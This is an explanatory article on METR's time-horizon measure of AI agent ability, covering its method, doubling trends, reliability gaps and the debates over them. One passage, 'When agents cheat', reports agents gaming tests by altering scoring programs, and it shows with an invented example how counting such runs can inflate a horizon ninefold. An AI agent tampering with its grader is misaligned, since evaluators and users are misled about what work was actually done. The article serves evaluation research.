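# Why AI agents with long task horizons still fail most realistic projects, and when that may change

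## What a task horizon measures

An AI agent is a language model running inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts at a problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's ability by its 50 percent task horizon. This is the length of task the agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a faster doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

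Agents do much worse on whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index, a test from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gives agents complete projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and human evaluators compare each result with the freelancer's. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best agent matched or beat the freelancer on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025 and on 16.1 percent by July 2026.

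The median project in the index takes a professional around 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI, while the longest horizon on METR's chart had reached about 16 hours by May 2026. On a simple reading, an agent with a 16-hour horizon should finish about half of those projects. The comparison is loose because the results come from different models. The 16.1 percent result is for Anthropic's Fable 5, as The Decoder reports, and the 16-hour horizon is for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Even so, a large gap remains, and part of it comes from how METR constructs the horizon.

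### How METR builds a horizon

Kwa and colleagues started with a collection of 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a set of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems that take people from a minute to 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine learning research, and the team wrote 66 very short ones to measure old, weak models. In one of the shortest, a model picks the shell script out of four file names, which takes a person three seconds. In one of the longer ones, it rewrites part of a trading simulator to run 30 times faster on a graphics chip, which takes a person about eight hours. Every task has to be a single coherent unit of work. A thousand one-hour math problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at the same time.

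METR then hires people to do the tasks. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The contractors were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and METR paid bonuses for finishing and for finishing fast. A task's human baseline time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which reduces the effect of one very slow worker compared with an ordinary mean. When METR has no usable timing, its researchers estimate one, which is common for long tasks. In the enlarged suite of 228 tasks, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

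The agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the 2025 paper and six in METR's current procedure. A program marks each run a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring program instead of doing the task, and correct those results.

What remains is to relate success to length. METR fits this curve for each agent:

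p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that the agent completes a given task, and t is the task's human baseline time. The fit estimates h, the agent's 50 percent horizon, and β (beta), which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and "log" is the natural logarithm. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the agent has a 50 percent chance of success. The fitted values of h and β are the ones that make the observed successes and failures most likely. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that variants of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

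The same equation is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log h − log t)

Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, whether from one hour to two or from eight to sixteen.

An invented agent with five invented tasks, all weighted equally, shows the arithmetic.

| Task | Human baseline time | Successes in 6 runs | Chance on the fitted curve |
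|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a broken import | 15 minutes | 6 | 94% |
| Convert a data file | 1 hour | 4 | 79% |
| Track down a memory leak | 4 hours | 3 | 50% |
| Speed up a simulator | 16 hours | 2 | 21% |
| Write a small compiler | 64 hours | 0 | 6% |

The best fit has h = 4 hours and β ≈ 0.97. The curve crosses 50 percent in the middle of the range because the successes on the shorter tasks mirror the failures on the longer ones. For the one-hour task, the log-odds are 0.97 × log(4/1), or about 1.35, which is a 79 percent chance of success. The 80 percent horizon, the task length at which the same curve passes through 80 percent, is 58 minutes. The calculation does not use the time the agent took.

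### What a 16-hour horizon does not mean

An agent's 16-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do every job that takes a person 16 hours. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and agents' abilities vary widely between fields. In a January 2026 note, one of the main METR researchers behind the original paper wrote that horizons in mathematics are close to those for software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a reply to the excitement over the 16-hour figure, gives watching a new two-hour film and discussing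 its plot sensibly as an example of something agents can't do. The variation between fields matters for the freelance projects, many of which involve 3D modeling, video, audio or graphic design.

Even within software, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length does much better on some of those tasks than on others. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed on every run for another third, and its results varied between runs only on the rest. So when someone gives such an agent a particular two-hour task, the agent will often either succeed every time or fail every time, and the person may not know which.

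The third misreading is that the agent replaces two days of a worker's time. A person who delegates a task must check whether the agent succeeded, and fix or redo the work if it did not. The January note adds that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more, because errors are costly or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon would not double the work automated either. The agent might need help half as often, but its failures would probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

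The number is also very imprecise. METR estimated a task horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, and the upper end of the curve can't be estimated well without enough tasks that the model fails. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

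### Whose hours count

A task horizon is expressed in human working time, which METR measured by timing people who had the necessary skills but had never seen the particular code. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. An employee who knows the project would need less time.

Kwa and colleagues made a rough comparison of how long maintainers and outside contractors took on five real issues from an internal code repository. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue, which called for simple comments across ten Python files, took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor 93. The models available then failed it in all of about 30 runs. Across the five issues, the agents' results fitted the contractors' times reasonably well but the maintainers' times badly. The contractors often did not know the tools, while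 the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of a working codebase.

The measured horizon depends on whose completion times are used. If insiders could do each of the five invented tasks above in a quarter of the listed time, the same thirty runs would give a horizon of one hour instead of four. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a sceptical reading of horizon forecasts, Naam estimates that specialists are up to ten times as fast as METR's generally skilled workers.

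Dividing every horizon by ten would be a mistake, though. METR's comparison rests on four issues that took maintainers between 5 and 20 minutes, and a newcomer spends much of such a short job finding his way around. That share shrinks as tasks get longer, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the plain-language companion to the paper. Nobody has measured the insider's advantage on 16-hour tasks in this way. Context probably explains little of the result on freelance projects, since the professionals there were also outsiders working from a client's brief. It should matter more for work inside a company.

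Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR based its results on timings from a very small and biased sample of its own peers. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the people they had timed, they got a human horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid those people for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this is artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded giving up early and moving on. But METR sets a task's length using only successful attempts, so if the people who failed would have needed longer, the long tasks take people longer than their labels indicate, and the agents' horizons are too low.

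A reanalysis from late November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), estimated the size of these errors. It found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, as expected if the error is similar for tasks of all lengths. But if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the trend itself could be off, and the public data do not allow a test of this. On this evidence, Witkin's objection weakens any single horizon estimate more than it weakens the estimated growth rate.

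### Messiness, automatic scoring and human review

Messiness refers to features that make real work harder than test tasks of the same length, such as unclear goals, scattered information and missing feedback. Lee's description of office work covers many of these features, since tasks depend on other tasks and other people, and the goal may shift along the way. Kwa and colleagues score messiness by giving a task one point for each of 16 features, including a novel situation, a limited resource that the worker can use up, and an environment that changes by itself. Their longer tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so the suite covers only the tidy end of the range. Agents did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict, but Kwa and colleagues concede that their method was biased toward finding this effect,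 because they picked features they already expected to trouble current models.

Automatic scoring means that a program decides whether the work succeeded, for instance by running software tests or measuring how fast the finished code runs. It is cheap and consistent, and METR could hardly grade a thousand or so runs per model without it. But it only works for tasks with an answer that a program can check, which leaves out most work that calls for taste or a judgment about what the client wanted. AI companies also train their models by reinforcement learning, rewarding attempts that pass an automatic check, so any task that a program can grade resembles what the models have practiced most. According to METR's January note, this makes it hard to build gradable tasks that do not overstate how well agents do in practice.

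In human review, a qualified person judges whether they would accept the work as delivered. For the internal issues described above, METR's maintainers graded each solution as they would a colleague's proposed change to the code. A solution scored 1 if they could merge it as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small but necessary changes, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework. Of two solutions that pass the tests, one can score 1 and the other 0. Scores also depend on the reviewer. Maintainers' scores correlated with one another at 88 to 91 percent, and contractors' at only 50 to 60 percent. The Remote Labor Index applies human review to whole projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the index's automation rate as the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's deliverable at least as good as the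 paid professional's.

METR itself has begun to move in this direction. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published its updated evaluation in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The evaluation includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. One task asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful.

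## The trend on automatically scored tasks

METR's series begins in February 2019 with GPT-2, which had a time horizon of two seconds. By February 2026 the best model had a horizon of about 12 hours. That is roughly 14 doublings in seven years, or one every six months on average. The pace varied, and METR has changed its tasks, software and statistics along the way, so the doubling time depends on the years and the version of the task suite used.

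### How the estimates have changed

To get a doubling time, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log₂ h(d) = log₂ h₀ + d / T

Here h₀ is the horizon at the start of the period, d is the number of days since then, and T is the doubling time. The line rises by one every T days, which means the horizon has doubled.

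In January 2026 METR introduced the enlarged suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). METR added 73 tasks, revised 53 and removed 15. The removed tasks generally had confusing instructions, were easy to cheat on or had errors in their scoring programs. METR then recalculated the doubling time for three periods. Confidence intervals are in brackets where METR gave them.

| Models released | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year at the TH1.1 rate |
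|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onward | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7 times |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The two figures for 2019 onward agree partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running those models on the new tasks. The "four months" figure in much of the press coverage, including Newsroom America's, is close to the 131-day estimate.

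Both suites show faster growth in recent years, but the new tasks make the acceleration look larger. On TH1.1, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The change of software had less effect. When METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software, every new estimate fell within the interval for the old one, although GPT-4o and o3 did slightly better with the old software. The 89-day figure is the weakest in the table because it rests on the fewest models and METR gave no interval for it.

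The next table lists time horizons for selected models. The estimates down to Claude Opus 4.5 are from January 2026, and the last two were made later.

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon, first suite | 50 percent horizon, TH1.1 | Interval, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min | 4 min | 2–7 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 1 h | 32 min – 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min – 3 h 21 min |
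| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 26 min | 1 h 41 min | 58 min – 2 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min – 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 11 h 59 min | 5–66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | early 2026 | – | about 16 h | at the limit of the suite |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which cut its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. The fitting program had included a penalty on the slope that made every curve a little too flat. A strong model passes most tasks in the suite, and a flatter curve fitted to its results falls to 50 percent at a longer task length. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 14 and a half hours to just under 12. The correction had a smaller effect on older models, so it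 also made the recent trend slightly less steep.

The chart has had few additions since. METR added Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, with the warning about values above 16 hours, but has no horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. Estimates for newer models are therefore indirect. Naam reproduces one by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to infer that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This assumes that the earlier relation between the index and the horizon still holds for task lengths at which METR has hardly any tasks.

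Kinniment and colleagues tried to extend the range in METR's November 2026 update, which describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in its title. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

### Why the level is so uncertain

The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee notes that the interval is too wide to tell whether the jump is real. Cotra (2026), a member of METR's own staff, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

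Horizon estimates are uncertain mainly because the suite has few long tasks. According to METR, no task takes more than 30 hours, and the choice of tasks can shift a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimate when the suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and 2.3 times when it had 31.

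A few tasks can still change a model's measured horizon substantially. When METR left out the public tasks, which make up about 15 percent of the suite, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came mainly from four machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, which Claude Opus 4.5 had passed in 0 to 50 percent of its runs and Opus 4.6 passed in 86 to 100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are genuine, since Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimization problems.

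The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Strong models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. Under a logistic curve, such failures are almost impossible unless the curve is fairly flat, so a few of them flatten the fit and lengthen the 50 percent horizon. When METR refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Across all the curve shapes METR tried, the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5.

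The human completion times used to measure task length are also noisy. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. This noise inflates the horizons of the best models, because the tasks labeled longest tend to be those whose lengths were overestimated. When METR capped all task lengths at eight hours, recent horizons fell by 10 to 15 percent. A simulation that tried to remove all the noise suggested a cut of about 30 percent, but METR could not rule out anything from no cut to 60 percent. ErnestScribbler's adjustment for failed human attempts raises the horizons instead.

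### When agents cheat

METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs. When its reviewers confirm that an agent cheated, for example by altering the scoring program, they can count the run as a failure because the agent did not do the work, drop it because it doesn't show whether the agent could have done the work honestly, or let the pass stand.

The choice makes little difference if a model cheats rarely or only on short tasks. It can make an enormous difference on long ones. Take the invented agent from the previous section, which had a horizon of four hours after 30 runs on five tasks. Suppose it had cheated in two of its four failed runs on the 16-hour task and in three of its six failed runs on the 64-hour task. The same 30 runs then give three horizons:

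| Treatment of the five cheating runs | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4 hours |
| Drop them | 5 hours |
| Count them as passes | 37 hours |

Five runs change the result ninefold because they are all on the longest tasks, where there is little other data to fit the curve to. A real suite has many more tasks, but only a few are long enough to test the strongest models, so the choice of rule affects those models' horizons the most.

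### Why the slope is steadier

A large error in the level of the trend can leave the doubling time unchanged. If all of METR's human times were twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would be too, and log₂ h would be too high by exactly one. The line on the chart would be higher but have the same slope, so only the dates at which models reach a given horizon would change. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for a systematic error amounts to 1.2 doublings, or a shift of about five months at the 131-day rate.

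ErnestScribbler treated the human time for each task as uncertain instead of exactly known. He carried that uncertainty through to the horizons and then to the trend, including the uncertainty from tasks that had few attempts or that no person completed. The intervals around the horizons became 14 percent wider, while the doubling time barely changed.

The slope changes if the error in METR's task times grows or shrinks with task length. Suppose the times were right for 15-minute tasks but three times too long for 16-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between. A model that went from the shorter length to the longer would appear to gain six doublings but would really gain only 4.4, so a measured doubling time of 89 days would really be 121 days. METR found that its longest task times are probably too high, which suggests an error in this direction. If METR gave its harder tasks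 to stronger people, the error would run the other way, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

A more basic question is whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for an AI in the first place. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a flexible one:

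log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is an AI system's ability, and f is a curve that converts human time into difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used the same f for every system and required only that it never fall as tasks get longer, so the data determine its shape. A fuller version of the model also gives each task its own difficulty, since two tasks that take people equally long may not be equally hard for an AI. They checked the models by fitting them to four fifths of the data and predicting the remaining fifth. The new models predicted success better than a version of METR's curve with a single slope for all systems, which had done better than METR's standard method.

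The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI, a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder than one that takes two minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and they find human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall.

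The dates don't suggest that the easy middle of the scale accounts for any of the recent acceleration, because progress was slower on that stretch and faster on the steep stretch after it. On Lee's rounded figures, the best horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months. It then rose to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every three and a half months. Even at 5 hours, the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, the later doubling time would be under five months. If anything, the correction makes progress since 2024 look more impressive. However, the steep part of f above eight hours depends on the same few long tasks and guessed times as everything else.

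Forecasts of how long the trend will continue differ. METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and found that the exponential fitted much better. But that test covered only AI models released up to March 2025. A later analysis of the TH1.1 data, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found four reasonable statistical models that fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts. Another analysis, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning much faster than its total computing budget only while that share is small.

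Forecasts based on the trend have so far been too low. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under 15 hours. Extending the 2019–2025 trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. The longest horizon on METR's chart passed 15 hours in May, although by then the measurements were at the limit of what the task suite could support.

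### What the trend leaves out

All of these re-analyses use runs that a program marked as passes or failures. They can show that the trend does not depend much on how METR timed people or which curve it fitted, but not what would happen if a client or a colleague had to accept the work.

Suppose each model's horizon under human review were a tenth of METR's estimate. If that ratio were the same for every model, the horizon under human review would double just as fast as METR's but stay 3.3 doublings behind, or about 14 months at the 131-day rate. If the ratio fell as models improved, it would grow more slowly or not at all. The automatically scored runs are compatible with either case.

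METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, which is some evidence for steady growth beyond its own tasks. But a horizon depends on the test as well as the model. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical puzzles, concludes that the result varies with the human baseline, the type of task and the mix of attempts. Switching from automatic scoring to human review changes the test more than switching between sets of puzzles does.

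METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes projects hard to finish. Among the differences METR itself lists, as quoted by Witkin, are that no task involves coordinating or competing with other agents and that very few are punishing. On a project with a client, an early error can spoil everything that follows.

There is reason to expect the ratio to worsen, because companies train their models on tasks that a program can check. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools and has not been a focus of recent reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are hard to check. It also cautions that it has only about a year of WeirdML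 results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

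## The gap between 50 and 80 percent reliability

An agent fails about half the time on tasks at its 50 percent horizon, and few people would hand a project to an agent that unreliable. Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 80 percent horizons were a quarter to a sixth as long as their 50 percent horizons. Both grew at nearly the same pace, doubling every 204 days at 80 percent and every 207 days at 50 percent.

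The 50 and 80 percent horizons grow at the same exponential rate, so the 80 percent horizon reaches any given length a fixed time after the 50 percent horizon does. This delay depends on the doubling time and on the ratio between the two horizons. The size of the ratio is disputed, especially for success rates above 80 percent.

This gap helps explain why people hesitate to delegate long tasks. It does not explain why agents finish so few freelance projects, because the Remote Labor Index's automation rate is an average success rate with no reliability threshold. On a curve like METR's, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, five times its 80 percent horizon, would complete about 57 percent of 11.5-hour tasks, far more than the 16.1 percent achieved by the best agent on the index.

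### How the slope sets the factor

METR reads the 80 percent horizon off the logistic curve already fitted for an agent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the task length t_p at which the chance of success is p:

t_p = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8, the fraction (1 − p)/p is 1/4, so the 50 percent horizon is 4^(1/β) times as long as the 80 percent horizon. This ratio grows as the curve gets flatter, from 4 at a slope of β = 1 to about 6 at β = 0.77.

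The table shows both horizons for some of METR's models. It keeps the two versions of the task suite apart.

| Model | First suite, 50% and 80% | Factor | TH1.1, 50% and 80% | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min, 15 min | 3.7 | 1 h, 10 min | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min, 27 min | 5.1 | 3 h 34 min, 32 min | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min, 27 min | 10.7 | 5 h 20 min, 42 min | 7.6 |
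| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 11 h 59 min, 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 5 h 42 min, 54 min | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 5 h 50 min, 1 h 30 min | 3.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | – | – | at least 16 h, 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 |

The 50 and 80 percent horizons are comparable only when they come from the same suite. Dividing Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon on TH1.1 by its 80 percent horizon on the first suite gives a factor of 12, which is wrong for both suites. The change of suite narrowed the gap for Opus 4.5 and widened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The factors for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little high, because they predate METR's March 2026 correction, which generally raised 80 percent horizons.

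The factor reached 10 or more for two Claude models and then fell to about 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it does not rise steadily as models improve. One reason is that METR's curve has only two parameters and cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. As METR explained in its January note, an agent that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80 percent horizon. On the first suite, Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon almost two hours longer than that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month, but an 80 percent horizon five minutes shorter. That could mean Opus 4.5 was less reliable on half-hour tasks, or only that its successes on long tasks had flattened the curve.

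Failures on very short tasks also flatten the curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6, the model's 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and the gap between its 50 and 80 percent horizons shrank from a factor of 10 to about 4. Other reasonable ways of drawing the curve raised the 80 percent horizons of recent models by up to 100 percent.

METR tested which kind of curve predicts best by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting each curve to an agent's other results and using it to predict the missing ones. A logistic curve with a single slope for all agents did best. Under that model, the same factor separates every agent's 50 and 80 percent horizons, so most of the variation in the table is noise from estimating each slope separately, and the 80 percent horizon doubles exactly as fast as the 50 percent horizon.

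Errors in the human baseline times also widen the gap. If a task labeled as 30 minutes takes people three hours, an agent's failure on it looks like unreliability at short tasks. METR roughly estimates that removing this noise would raise 80 percent horizons by about 20 percent, though anything from zero to 50 percent is possible. But when METR dropped the public tasks, the 80 percent horizons of most recent models fell. A factor of about five between the 50 and 80 percent horizons seems a fair working figure.

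### From a factor to a delay

If the 50 percent horizon is R times the 80 percent horizon and both double every T months, the delay between them is

delay = T × log₂ R

A factor of 5 is 2.3 doublings. That means a delay of 16 months at the 2025 paper's long-run rate of seven months per doubling, or 8 months at 3.6 months per doubling, METR's first-suite estimate for models released since 2024. An error in the factor has a limited effect because the delay depends on its logarithm, so a factor of 10 instead of 5 would add only one doubling.

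The published horizons support this fairly well. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 percent reliability. GPT-5 had passed that length at 50 percent about eight months earlier. Opus 4.6 reached 70 minutes at 80 percent about ten months after o3 had passed 70 minutes at 50 percent. These lags are rough, since the GPT-5 and o3 horizons predate the March correction and horizons rise in jumps as new models are released.

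The formula assumes that the factor stays the same. Neither the 2025 data nor the up-and-down pattern in the table suggests that it is growing.

### Agents with a half-life

The logistic curve describes how success falls with length but gives no reason for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, took one from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task, given that it has not yet gone wrong. Minutes here are minutes of human working time. This chance is the hazard rate, and when it is constant, success decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50 percent horizon as the half-life:

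p = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. An agent with an eight-hour half-life has a 50 percent chance of finishing an eight-hour task and a 25 percent chance of finishing a 16-hour one. On this account, longer tasks are less likely to succeed because every part has to succeed and the agent is poor at recovering from its earlier mistakes.

Solving for the task length at success rate p gives t_p = h × log p / log 0.5, where h is the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon is therefore about a third (0.32) of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about 1/70 of it.

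Ord's curve has one parameter and METR's has two, but he judged by eye that his fitted about equally well. His curve also explains why horizons at different success rates double at the same pace. If models' hazard rates halve every seven months, the horizon at every success rate doubles over the same period.

Constant hazard predicts a factor of 3.1 between the 50 and 80 percent horizons, but every factor in the table above is larger. Ord knew that the factor for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 4 and attributed the difference to noisy data, which was reasonable for one model but is less convincing for seven. The people METR timed did not fit constant hazard either. About half of them succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, so constant hazard predicts that about 6 percent would succeed at 12 hours, but more than 20 percent did.

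### Falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption by fitting a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter to Ord's:

p = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ (kappa) sets how the hazard changes during a task. When κ is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. When κ is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it does for a car part that wears out. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first.

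Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every AI model in METR's data. The best models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, compared with about 0.37 for people. Newer models had much lower hazards overall, but their κ was no lower, which suggested to Hamilton that bigger models make fewer errors without getting better at recovering from them. He warned that the estimates for weak models rest on little data.

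In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He noted that a curve with an extra parameter always fits better, but the estimates of that parameter, κ, were significantly below 1 for every model, which indicates a falling hazard. This means that an agent with a given 50 percent horizon succeeds more often on very long tasks than he had predicted, and less often on short ones.

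The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours. The logistic column assumes that the 80 percent horizon is one-fifth as long, and the Weibull column uses κ = 0.6 because Ord saw the models cluster around that value.

| Success rate | Logistic | Constant hazard | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 3 h 12 min | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 25 min |
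| 90% | 1 h 15 min | 2 h 26 min | 42 min |
| 99% | 5 min | 14 min | 50 s |

The longest estimate is about twice the shortest at 80 percent reliability and 17 times the shortest at 99 percent. In the logistic formula above, a fivefold gap at 80 percent means β = 0.86, and 99^(1/0.86) is about 200, so the 99 percent horizon is about 1/200 of the 50 percent one. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99 percent horizon would trail the 50 percent horizon by 22 months under constant hazard, 28 months under the logistic curve and 37 months under the Weibull curve. If they double every seven months, the delays range from three and a half to almost six years.

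METR's data are not enough to determine which curve is right at high reliability. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven language models and the logistic curve for seven others, with a slight overall preference for the logistic. Ord estimates that the 99 percent horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull fit as under the logistic. He considers the Weibull slightly more plausible before looking at the data, but his main conclusion is that 99 percent horizons are deeply uncertain.

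METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, according to its January note. An agent that fails 1 percent of the time would fail about three of those 300, which is barely enough to estimate its failure rate. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2 percent of them were broken, no agent could score above 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would be zero. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to those at 50 and 80 percent, but it has no measurements to confirm this.

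### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

METR's curve gives a model the same chance of success on all tasks that take humans the same time. Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the reanalysis that fitted four trends to the TH1.1 data, drops this assumption. It estimates a separate difficulty for each task based on which models solve it. In this analysis, difficulty depends partly on the task's length and partly on a random component.

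The random component is large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the multiple is about 23.

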